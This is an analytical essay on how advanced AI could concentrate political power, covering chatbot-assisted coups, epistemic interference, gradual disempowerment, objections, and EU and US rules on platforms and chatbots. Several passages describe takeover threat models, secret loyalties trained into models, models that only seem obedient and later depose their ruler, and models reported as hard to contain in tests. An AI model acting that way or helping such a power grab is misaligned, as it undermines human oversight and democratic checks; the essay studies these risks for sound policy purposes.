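In experiments, the effects of chatbots often shrank within weeks, but this offers little reassurance because plotters might need officers to believe something for only a few hours. They would also need to mislead only thousands of officers, rather than millions of voters. However, no experiment has tested whether people would believe a chatbot about what their colleagues are doing in an emergency, and officers could telephone each other. A coup of this kind is much more plausible if officers have no independent way to check what the chatbot tells them.

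#### How much history can tell us

Military and other elites staged more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. Davidson is more worried about executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power. Venezuela, for example, had been a democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Leaders who try this need supporters and have to justify each step to them, whereas AI workers would not require any justification.

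Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its weapons to take over its own country. He says this is because a manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and because armies buy from many suppliers, so several companies would have to conspire. Both obstacles remain, but autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company whose AI designed most of the weapons would not need to conspire with others.

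### Keeping people from noticing or resisting

Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, has a strong reason to prevent a seizure of power because it would be bad for them. 80,000 Hours uses the term "epistemic interference" for what might stop them from recognising the danger and acting together. It treats this as one of three routes to concentrated power, along with power grabs and economic dominance. The three can reinforce each other.

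Secrecy could help people in the early stages of a power grab, because outsiders cannot object if they do not know what a company's best model can do or who may use it. Companies also have honest reasons for secrecy, since details of a model's abilities may help thieves or rivals. For now, companies cannot keep everything secret. Mills learned about the unreleased models because many insiders were worried enough to talk. If AI replaced those employees, journalists would have fewer people to ask, so premise 4 becomes more plausible if premise 1 is true.

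Biased AI advisers could protect a company's growing wealth. 80,000 Hours imagines an American president who wants to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind the country's AI. Economic models built on the company's systems predict collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger fails. Citizens consult AI assistants made by the merging companies and get persuasive arguments that the merger is in the national interest. The president gives up, and without any use of force, the company becomes richer and better able to influence the next decision.

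The bias could be unintentional, since a company might never examine whether its training methods make a model favour the company's interests. But the scenario depends on everyone getting advice from the same few sources. If universities, unions and rival companies had their own models, someone would probably publish a different forecast.

Persuasion campaigns could target officials as well as the public. An AI system could study each member of Congress and offer money, arguments or help with re-election. Much of this resembles lobbying, and an offer of campaign help works without changing what anyone believes. The new element would be how much skilled attention one company could give each of the 535 members. Rapid change could make such campaigns harder to resist, because only those with the best AI might understand events in time to respond.

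80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference the "least well-studied" of its three routes. It says its list may include things that turn out not to be problems, and it doubts that such interference could produce extreme concentration of power on its own. Tech Policy Press' *AI inequality and democratic backsliding* argues that ownership, and the balance of power between labour and capital, threaten democracy more fundamentally than manipulated information does. On that view, democracy would still be in danger even if premise 4 were wrong.

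#### Would people trust a biased adviser?

People might stop listening to AI systems that obviously served the powerful. In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, Zershaaneh Qureshi raised this possibility with Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind the Forethought report. Hadshar agreed that very bad advisers might do little harm, because people would stop using them. She worries more about a moderate bias that never gives users a strong enough reason to abandon the systems together. People learned to trust much of what they read on the internet, and she expects there to be so much information that nobody can follow events without AI.

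Hadshar also thinks the public may be a less important target than smaller groups that check the powerful, such as journalists and judges. Fisher's slanted chatbots swayed even people who recognised their bias, which partly supports her view. But almost all of the experiments studied ordinary people working alone, whereas a judge hears lawyers for both sides and a journalist can call someone who disagrees.

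### Losing power without a plot

Most people could also lose power without anyone planning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work. This dependence on human work is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

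Competition could gradually remove human control. A company that keeps people in charge of its investments may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. A state that automates its army may lead worried neighbours to automate theirs. Each decision can be sensible for the people who make it, and every AI system involved may do exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies and states that refuse to automate will lose out to those that do.

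The obvious remedies could make the problem worse. If AI took most jobs and the government supported everyone by taxing AI companies, people would depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Similarly, a state that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what they can read.

Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and the answers might be too complex for anyone to check. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could eventually pass to AI systems that nobody really directs, so it might not end up with a few people. Measures against plotters, such as dividing command of an army, would do little to prevent such a shift.

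Democracy might also survive only in form while a small group makes the real decisions. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, a *Journal of Democracy* essay, Jackson and Woolley (2025) warn that AI may speed up the concentration of wealth and power, "preserving only the façade of democracy". They also expect AI to replace some communication between politicians and voters, and economic trends to further weaken trustworthy news sources. This route is the closest of the three to existing problems because it doesn't require a coup or superhuman AI.

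Hadshar described to Qureshi how a lasting concentration of power might work in the United States. Small groups within the parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems from large technology companies, and those systems favour candidates who approve of the companies. Few people have jobs, so voters choose whoever offers the best payments from the state. Voters get richer and have little reason to complain. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what people think about new questions such as whether AI deserves rights. Everyone can still vote, but the candidates no longer disagree about the most important decisions.

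In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but Jedlička finds almost nothing in their account that slows the process. People who feel threatened form movements, change laws and reject products. Jedlička expects major social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI exists, because people react to what they think is coming.

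Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to overcome it. Their argument is most convincing where rivals are hard to control, as in an arms race between states. It is least convincing where one government can set the rules for everyone, as it does for working hours or food safety. Conflict would not necessarily protect democracy, since leaders often gain emergency powers during unrest.

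### Why it might last

Past dictatorships ended because rulers died, rivals defeated them or too many people stopped cooperating. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers who had seized power eventually handed it back because so much of society was dissatisfied. The officers could not run the country without the people who opposed them. With enough capable AI, a regime might replace those people, which would make strikes ineffective.

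AI could also weaken the other causes. A ruler's death might change little if AI systems went on pursuing the ruler's goals. Hadshar notes that foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union was losing a visible competition with countries that organised themselves differently. A government that dominated the world would have no such rivals. Several powers might also divide the world between them and have AI systems enforce the deal forever, although she is not sure this will be technically possible.

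Premise 5 has the least evidence behind it. Every government in history has depended on people, so we can't tell from past cases how long a government could last without depending on them. Premise 5 also requires rulers to keep control of their own machines for decades. Several of Mills's sources said that the strongest internal models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. A ruler who knew this would be foolish to trust such models with an army. Davidson replies that a model might only seem obedient. In that case the coup could still succeed, and the AI might later remove the ruler without returning power to the public.

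### Objections and replies

#### Competition between developers

No company has a monopoly on advanced AI, and rivals have reasons to expose or outdo each other. If one assistant became noticeably biased, users could move to another. Cheaper ways of improving models could also increase the number of leading companies. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with one leading developer than with several, but expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. It also thinks executives or officials could misuse their position even if several companies were equally capable.

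Competition reduces the power of each AI company, but it increases the power of customers, who can turn to another supplier. This can make it harder for a company to refuse a government. The Pentagon punished Anthropic in February 2026 for keeping limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

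#### A ceiling on persuasion

AI may never become much more persuasive than a skilled person. In the British experiments, extra computing power and personalisation made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Post-training helped more, so any limit may still be some way off. Davidson was surprised by research in which AI came close to the most persuasive people, although he was recalling it from memory. He expects strategic planning to improve later than persuasion, because it is harder to collect clear examples of which plans worked.

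A low limit on how persuasive AI can be would weaken premise 4 without defeating the whole argument. A person who controls obedient robots does not have to persuade anyone, and a government that no longer needs taxpayers can ignore their views. The limit would most weaken scenarios in which a company gains power by persuading voters or legislators to hand it over.

#### Existing institutions

Courts, legislatures, journalists and voters will not give up power willingly, and they have often defeated people who tried to take it. 80,000 Hours accepts that they may succeed again. Hadshar replies that checks and balances developed over centuries for people who work at human speed, and she doubts that they will automatically work against a leader with a vast AI workforce. The California judge ruled for Anthropic six months after the Pentagon acted, which is not slow for a court but would be if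 AI made several years' worth of progress in that time.

#### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and reject the view of AI as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects will take decades. One reason, which he and Kapoor give in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is that a new ability has little economic effect until someone builds products around it, organisations change how they work, and regulators allow it.

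If they are right, premise 1 will come true slowly or not at all, and people will keep their bargaining power while institutions adapt. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 do not refute this, because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organisations adopt it. Their essay still lists concentration of power among the large-scale risks of a normal technology, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that they never meant to trivialise the work of adapting to AI.

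Critics accept part of this view. *AI is not normal technology* agrees that adoption will be slow in fields where safety matters, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks what people will do once machines can think for them. When engines replaced muscle power, people could turn to mental work, but there may be no similar alternative this time.

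Slow adoption also protects less against AI developers. Anthropic could use Model 2 for its own coding without waiting for customers or for other organizations to change how they work. An AI company could therefore automate its own research years before AI transforms hospitals or tax offices. The company would still be far from controlling a country, which would require factories, weapons or the cooperation of officials, and the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to all of these.

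#### Could concentration be safer?

Some forms of concentration might reduce other dangers. A single developer would have no rivals to race against and could spend longer on safety. Fewer people would also have access to AI that could help make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously but thinks other measures could provide much of the same benefit. It also warns that the struggle to become the single developer could be dangerous. A company or state that expected the winner to rule forever would take far greater risks to avoid losing.

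#### Shifting power to someone else

Measures that limit one person's power can increase another's. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but it might help a president to do so. Hadshar gives the example of a well-meaning company that secretly builds its models so that it could disable them if a government used them in a coup. Auditors who prevented all secret loyalties would remove that safeguard too. Publicity is also risky, because it may give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, and leaders who expect others to try may do it first.

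Limiting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations raises the same problem, since somebody has to choose them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and they prefer to spread defences across society. 80,000 Hours recommends prioritising measures that a power-seeker would find hard to exploit, such as making AI companies more transparent. Hadshar would like several branches of government to have access to the best systems, so that a legislature or court could check the advice a president receives. But each additional user could misuse a dangerous model or let someone steal it.

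## Which laws and checks limit such influence?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that plainly forbids a company from favouring one party in its feed or its chatbot's answers. EU law makes the largest platforms assess the political risks of their systems and share data with researchers. American law mostly protects an owner's choices about what to show. Companies' own rules, auditors, journalists and employees therefore have to serve as the check on much of the influence that the law allows.

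| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Fully in force since 2024 | Large platforms must assess risks to elections, offer a feed without profiling and give researchers data |
| EU AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | In force since February 2025 | Forbids manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm |
| EU AI Act: rules for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 for systems meant to influence votes | Will require testing, records and human oversight |
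| EU regulation on political advertising | In force since October 2025 | Requires labels and restricts targeting |
| US First Amendment, as read in *Moody v. NetChoice* | Supreme Court precedent since July 2024 | Stops governments from rebalancing the opinions in a platform's feed |

### What the EU requires of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how their services could harm elections and public debate. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. The assessment must cover the design of their ranking algorithms. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay an independent firm to audit them every year.

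Platforms must also explain the main criteria behind their rankings. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data about risks to the public. If the platform objects that sharing the data would expose trade secrets, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. With such data, researchers could discover a special rule like the reported boost for Elon Musk's posts.

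But each company is the first to judge its own risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) finds that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. X's 2026 report does mention AI-generated intimate images, but mostly as a problem with material made elsewhere, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). A company that leaves its chatbot out of the assessment doesn't have to say how it will reduce the chatbot's risks. Chatbots that are not part of a social network are even harder to fit into rules written for platforms and search engines.

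Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting, for example, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. But in 2026, many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were investigating, because the regulators had evidence the auditors could not see. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, generally keeps that evidence confidential, so the public may learn least about the most disputed practices.

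Users who distrust a platform's ranking can switch to a feed that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. Szymielewicz writes in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that platforms do not make these feeds the default and that few people choose them, partly because they are hard to find and work poorly. Such feeds would protect users from rankings that exploit their personal data, but a platform could still push one party's posts to everybody, since that requires no profiling.

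### Enforcement against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. X had sold "verified" checkmarks without properly verifying who the buyers were, kept an advertising archive that was hard to use, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. None of these three breaches concerned a political slant. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each checkmark application. X also displayed paying subscribers' replies more prominently, so anyone could pay to reach more people.

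The decision names Musk personally, along with three of his companies, because he controls them. Owning a platform through a chain of companies therefore does not protect the owner from the DSA. But the fine, about $137 million, is less than a third of the $445 million Musk spent on federal races in the 2026 midterms. An owner who wants political influence might consider such a fine worth paying, although the DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

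The breach over research data matters most for detecting a slant. Graham and Andrejevic, for example, had only incomplete figures for Musk's reach. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to data and let them collect public posts automatically. Pala (2026) reports in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* that a board of national regulators had called X's original plan "overall inadequate". The Commission clarified several points before accepting the plan. X has six months to carry it out, so its effect on research is not yet known.

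X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, saying that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction, according to ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026). President Trump had called the fine censorship. Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports that a few weeks after the fine, the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. The Commission did not help its case by refusing to publish the decision. Alaphilippe, whose organisation had requested the decision, writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026) that the US House of Representatives released it instead.

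The Commission has moved more slowly on ranking. It began investigating X's ranking algorithm in December 2023. In January 2026, it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* that it was extending that investigation. The investigation now covers X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. A separate investigation of Grok's features on X, prompted by sexualised images of real people, was still open in early December 2026.

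In November 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's ranking algorithm, but it concerned the mental health effects of videos about sadness and body image. Szymielewicz describes enforcement on elections as cautious. The exception is an investigation of TikTok that followed Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which a little-known candidate took the lead after a huge campaign on the app. A platform can change its ranking in minutes and most election campaigns last months, so a ruling that takes years can only deter later attempts.

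### Manipulation and political advertising

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation whether or not it happens on a large platform. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the ban can apply even if nobody intended to deceive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final guidelines, which are not binding, also call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

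The ban would probably catch a companion chatbot that invented emergencies to make lonely users give their savings to a political party. It would probably miss a mild slant, because a voter who chooses a different candidate after reading a one-sided summary has not obviously suffered significant harm. Investigators also couldn't identify the affected voters if the slant changed only one vote in 200.

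The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, including those intended to influence how people vote. These rules would be more relevant, but they are not yet in force. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as their new start date. Even then, a company could say that its general-purpose chatbot is intended to answer questions and not to influence votes.

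The EU's regulation on political advertising requires political adverts to carry a label identifying them as political and showing who paid. Advertisers may not target people using sensitive data such as their ethnicity or political opinions. The regulation would cover a party that secretly paid a chatbot company to promote its candidate, but it is poorly suited to an owner who changes a ranking or a system prompt without being paid. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This may have strengthened the position of platform owners, because a party that a platform's ranking disfavours can no longer buy adverts there to reach people.

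### American protection for editorial choices

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court considered laws that Florida and Texas had passed to stop large platforms from suppressing conservative opinions. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform, much like a newspaper, makes editorial choices when it ranks and removes posts according to its own standards. The First Amendment protects those choices, and a state may not override them just because it wants a better balance of opinions.

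The majority left open whether this protection covers a feed that only responds to what users do, without applying the platform's own standards. Oddly, an owner who deliberately promotes one party may therefore have a stronger claim to protection than a company whose reply weight happens to favour that party. The law is less settled for chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case against the company Character.AI, declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

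Election law is a narrower check. American companies may not give candidates money or services, so a platform that secretly agreed with a campaign to promote the campaign's posts could be breaking the law. An owner who acts alone faces much less legal risk. In 2021 the Federal Election Commission dismissed a Republican complaint about Twitter, which had blocked links to a story about Joe Biden's son Hunter shortly before the 2020 election. The commission accepted that the company had acted for commercial reasons.

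### Companies' own rules

Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. By default, it should give balanced information on political questions and not share its opinions on contested issues. It should also refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

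OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Versions from 2025 said the model should not steer users towards an agenda of its own and should normally present contested subjects objectively. OpenAI also wrote that it would not allow its models to be used for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes.

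OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules for their own models, decide what those rules mean and can change them without anyone's consent. If training works as intended, the rules could stop a customer, or an employee acting alone, from using Claude to plan a campaign of voter intimidation, but they could not prevent Anthropic's leaders from training a new model that would not refuse. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its mainstream models, and the company trains some specialised models that do not fully follow it.

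Publication still makes such a change riskier for the company, because employees, journalists and customers can compare the old text with the new one and ask the company to explain any broken promise.

#### How companies measure even-handedness

The November 2025 version of Anthropic's political bias test used 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts on 150 topics. An AI grader judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model had refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

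OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader looked for five faults, such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies to the public, including those about recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If one reply in 100 were about politics, up to 1% of political replies would show such signs.

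These tests would catch a model that writes a good essay for one side and a weak one for the other. They could miss a model that helps both sides equally well but prefers one party's candidates, as later versions of GPT and Grok did in Parikh's test. An owner could also slant the model on a subject outside the list, or change the system prompt after the test. Both companies use AI models as graders, which may share the bias they are meant to detect, although outsiders can repeat Anthropic's test with a different grader.

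### Checks that do not depend on the controller

Outsiders and insiders can sometimes find what a company's own tests miss. The table gives one example of each for five such checks.

| Check | A failure it would catch | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audits through real users' accounts | A chatbot that uses its memory to discourage one party's supporters from voting | A slant on a question the auditors did not ask |
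| Published system prompts | A standing order to ignore criticism of the owner | A slant added in post-training |
| Whistleblower protection | An executive's order to boost their own posts | A slant that arose by accident and that nobody has noticed |
| Several suppliers for government | A developer that threatens to withdraw its model | A minister who gives every supplier's model the same improper instruction |
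| Users' choice of ranking algorithm | A default feed that favours the owner's allies | The same slant among people who never change the default |

The Princeton audits of ChatGPT show that researchers can run the first of these checks with a modest number of volunteers and without the company's cooperation. Audits are more informative if the company also publishes dated system prompts, because auditors can then compare answers before and after a change, as *The New York Times* did with Grok. But published prompts are useful only if they match the ones in use, which outsiders usually cannot confirm. Auditors also cannot use them to detect secret loyalties that a developer could build in through training.

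Whistleblowers have exposed things that no audit could, including the multiplier reportedly applied to Musk's posts. Their legal protection depends on what they report. EU law protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which include risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Someone who revealed a lawful slant in a chatbot's answers about an election might have no protection under either law.

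Giving users a wider choice of ranking algorithms would take some control from the platform's owner. Panoptykon, the Polish digital rights group where Szymielewicz works, campaigned in 2021 for the DSA to make large platforms accept rankings from other providers, and she still wants EU law to open this market. One such provider might favour posts that people on both political sides find constructive. The browser extension that reordered hostile posts on X shows that outsiders can already rerank a feed on a small scale. But whoever designs a ranking has to choose what it rewards, and Szymielewicz acknowledges that proposals to promote high-quality news face the difficulty of agreeing on what counts as quality.

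### The censor's toolkit

All these checks are meant to keep models and feeds within limits that somebody has to set. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, raise this problem with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They argue that its methods work equally well for any purpose, so researchers are unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit". A filter that recognises requests for bomb-making instructions can also recognise questions about a massacre that a government denies.

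A controller can impose opinions through training data, post-training, and system prompts or output filters. Changing the training data is the slowest method but has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat facts it never learned, whereas someone with access to the model can partly undo post-training. Progress in any of these methods helps both honest developers and censors. For example, a developer that trains a model on a written set of principles, as Anthropic does, can change those principles more easily than it could collect thousands of new human ratings. A state that controlled the developer could change them just as easily.

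Ball and Hackemann accept that people disagree about where free speech ends, so they reserve the word "misuse" for restrictions that either violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They cite China's output rules as an example of state control and Musk's changes to Grok as an example of private control.

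Better safeguards could also make it harder for users to get around censorship in AI models. Users can sometimes bypass a model's restrictions with a carefully worded prompt, called a jailbreak. Some people see jailbreaks as a way to protect freedom, much like the software that lets Chinese students read blocked websites. Criminals use jailbreaks too, so developers try to prevent them. A developer that prevented all jailbreaks would make its models harder to misuse, but users could no longer use jailbreaks to bypass censorship.

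Ball and Hackemann still want alignment research to continue. They cite reported suicides after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, the help unrestricted models could give terrorists, and the greater damage more autonomous systems could do. This leaves open whether anything can make the toolkit less useful to a censor.

#### Would censors manage without it?

A government that wants to control AI can ban foreign models, as China has done, but a ban is visible, and people who know about it can look for a way around it. Alignment methods can strengthen that control, because a chatbot that answers most questions well and quietly leaves out a few gives its users less reason to look elsewhere. Many of the students in Beijing did not look elsewhere even when access was free.

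#### Openness about who sets the values

Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Disclosure limits power only where courts, voters or customers can act on what they learn. It would work better against an owner who pretends to be neutral than against a government that is open about its control. China's rules for chatbots, for example, are public, and publishing them has not weakened them.

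A disclosed policy may also differ from a model's behaviour, so they call for standard tests that outsiders can run without the developer's help. Most existing tests cover a single country or the left-right political scale. A model could score as centrist on that scale and still give answers that excuse authoritarian government.

#### Limits on government demands

In the United States, the First Amendment would probably stop the government from dictating what chatbots tell the public. It is less effective when the government is a customer, as Trump's order on "woke AI" and the split rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrate. Ball and Hackemann also note that the amendment may protect private owners who manipulate their own systems.

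The three breaches in the X case concerned checkmarks, an advertising archive and access to data, so the case gives little support to the American complaint that the DSA is a tool of censorship. Other parts of the law support the complaint better. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections suggest that platforms could make posts less visible if fact-checkers have rated them false. During a serious threat to public security or health, the Commission can also order platforms to take measures for up to three months, and can extend this once by the same length. It has to publish the order, and the platform chooses the measures. But a company that could be fined 6% of its turnover may try to guess which opinions the regulator wants to see less often.

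A rule is harder to abuse if it prescribes a procedure instead of a result. A law can require a company to publish its system prompts, keep dated copies and test its chatbot with matching questions from both sides of an issue such as immigration, without prescribing the chatbot's conclusions. A later government could still amend the law to prescribe conclusions, but it would have to do so in public.

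#### Several models instead of one neutral one

Ball and Hackemann doubt that any model can be completely neutral, so they want users to have a choice of models, as readers have a choice of newspapers. No official would then need to define neutrality. But this approach fails if all the models have the same gap, for example because their developers apply one country's censorship everywhere or train them on the same state media. Users who compared several such models could take their agreement as a sign that the answer was complete.
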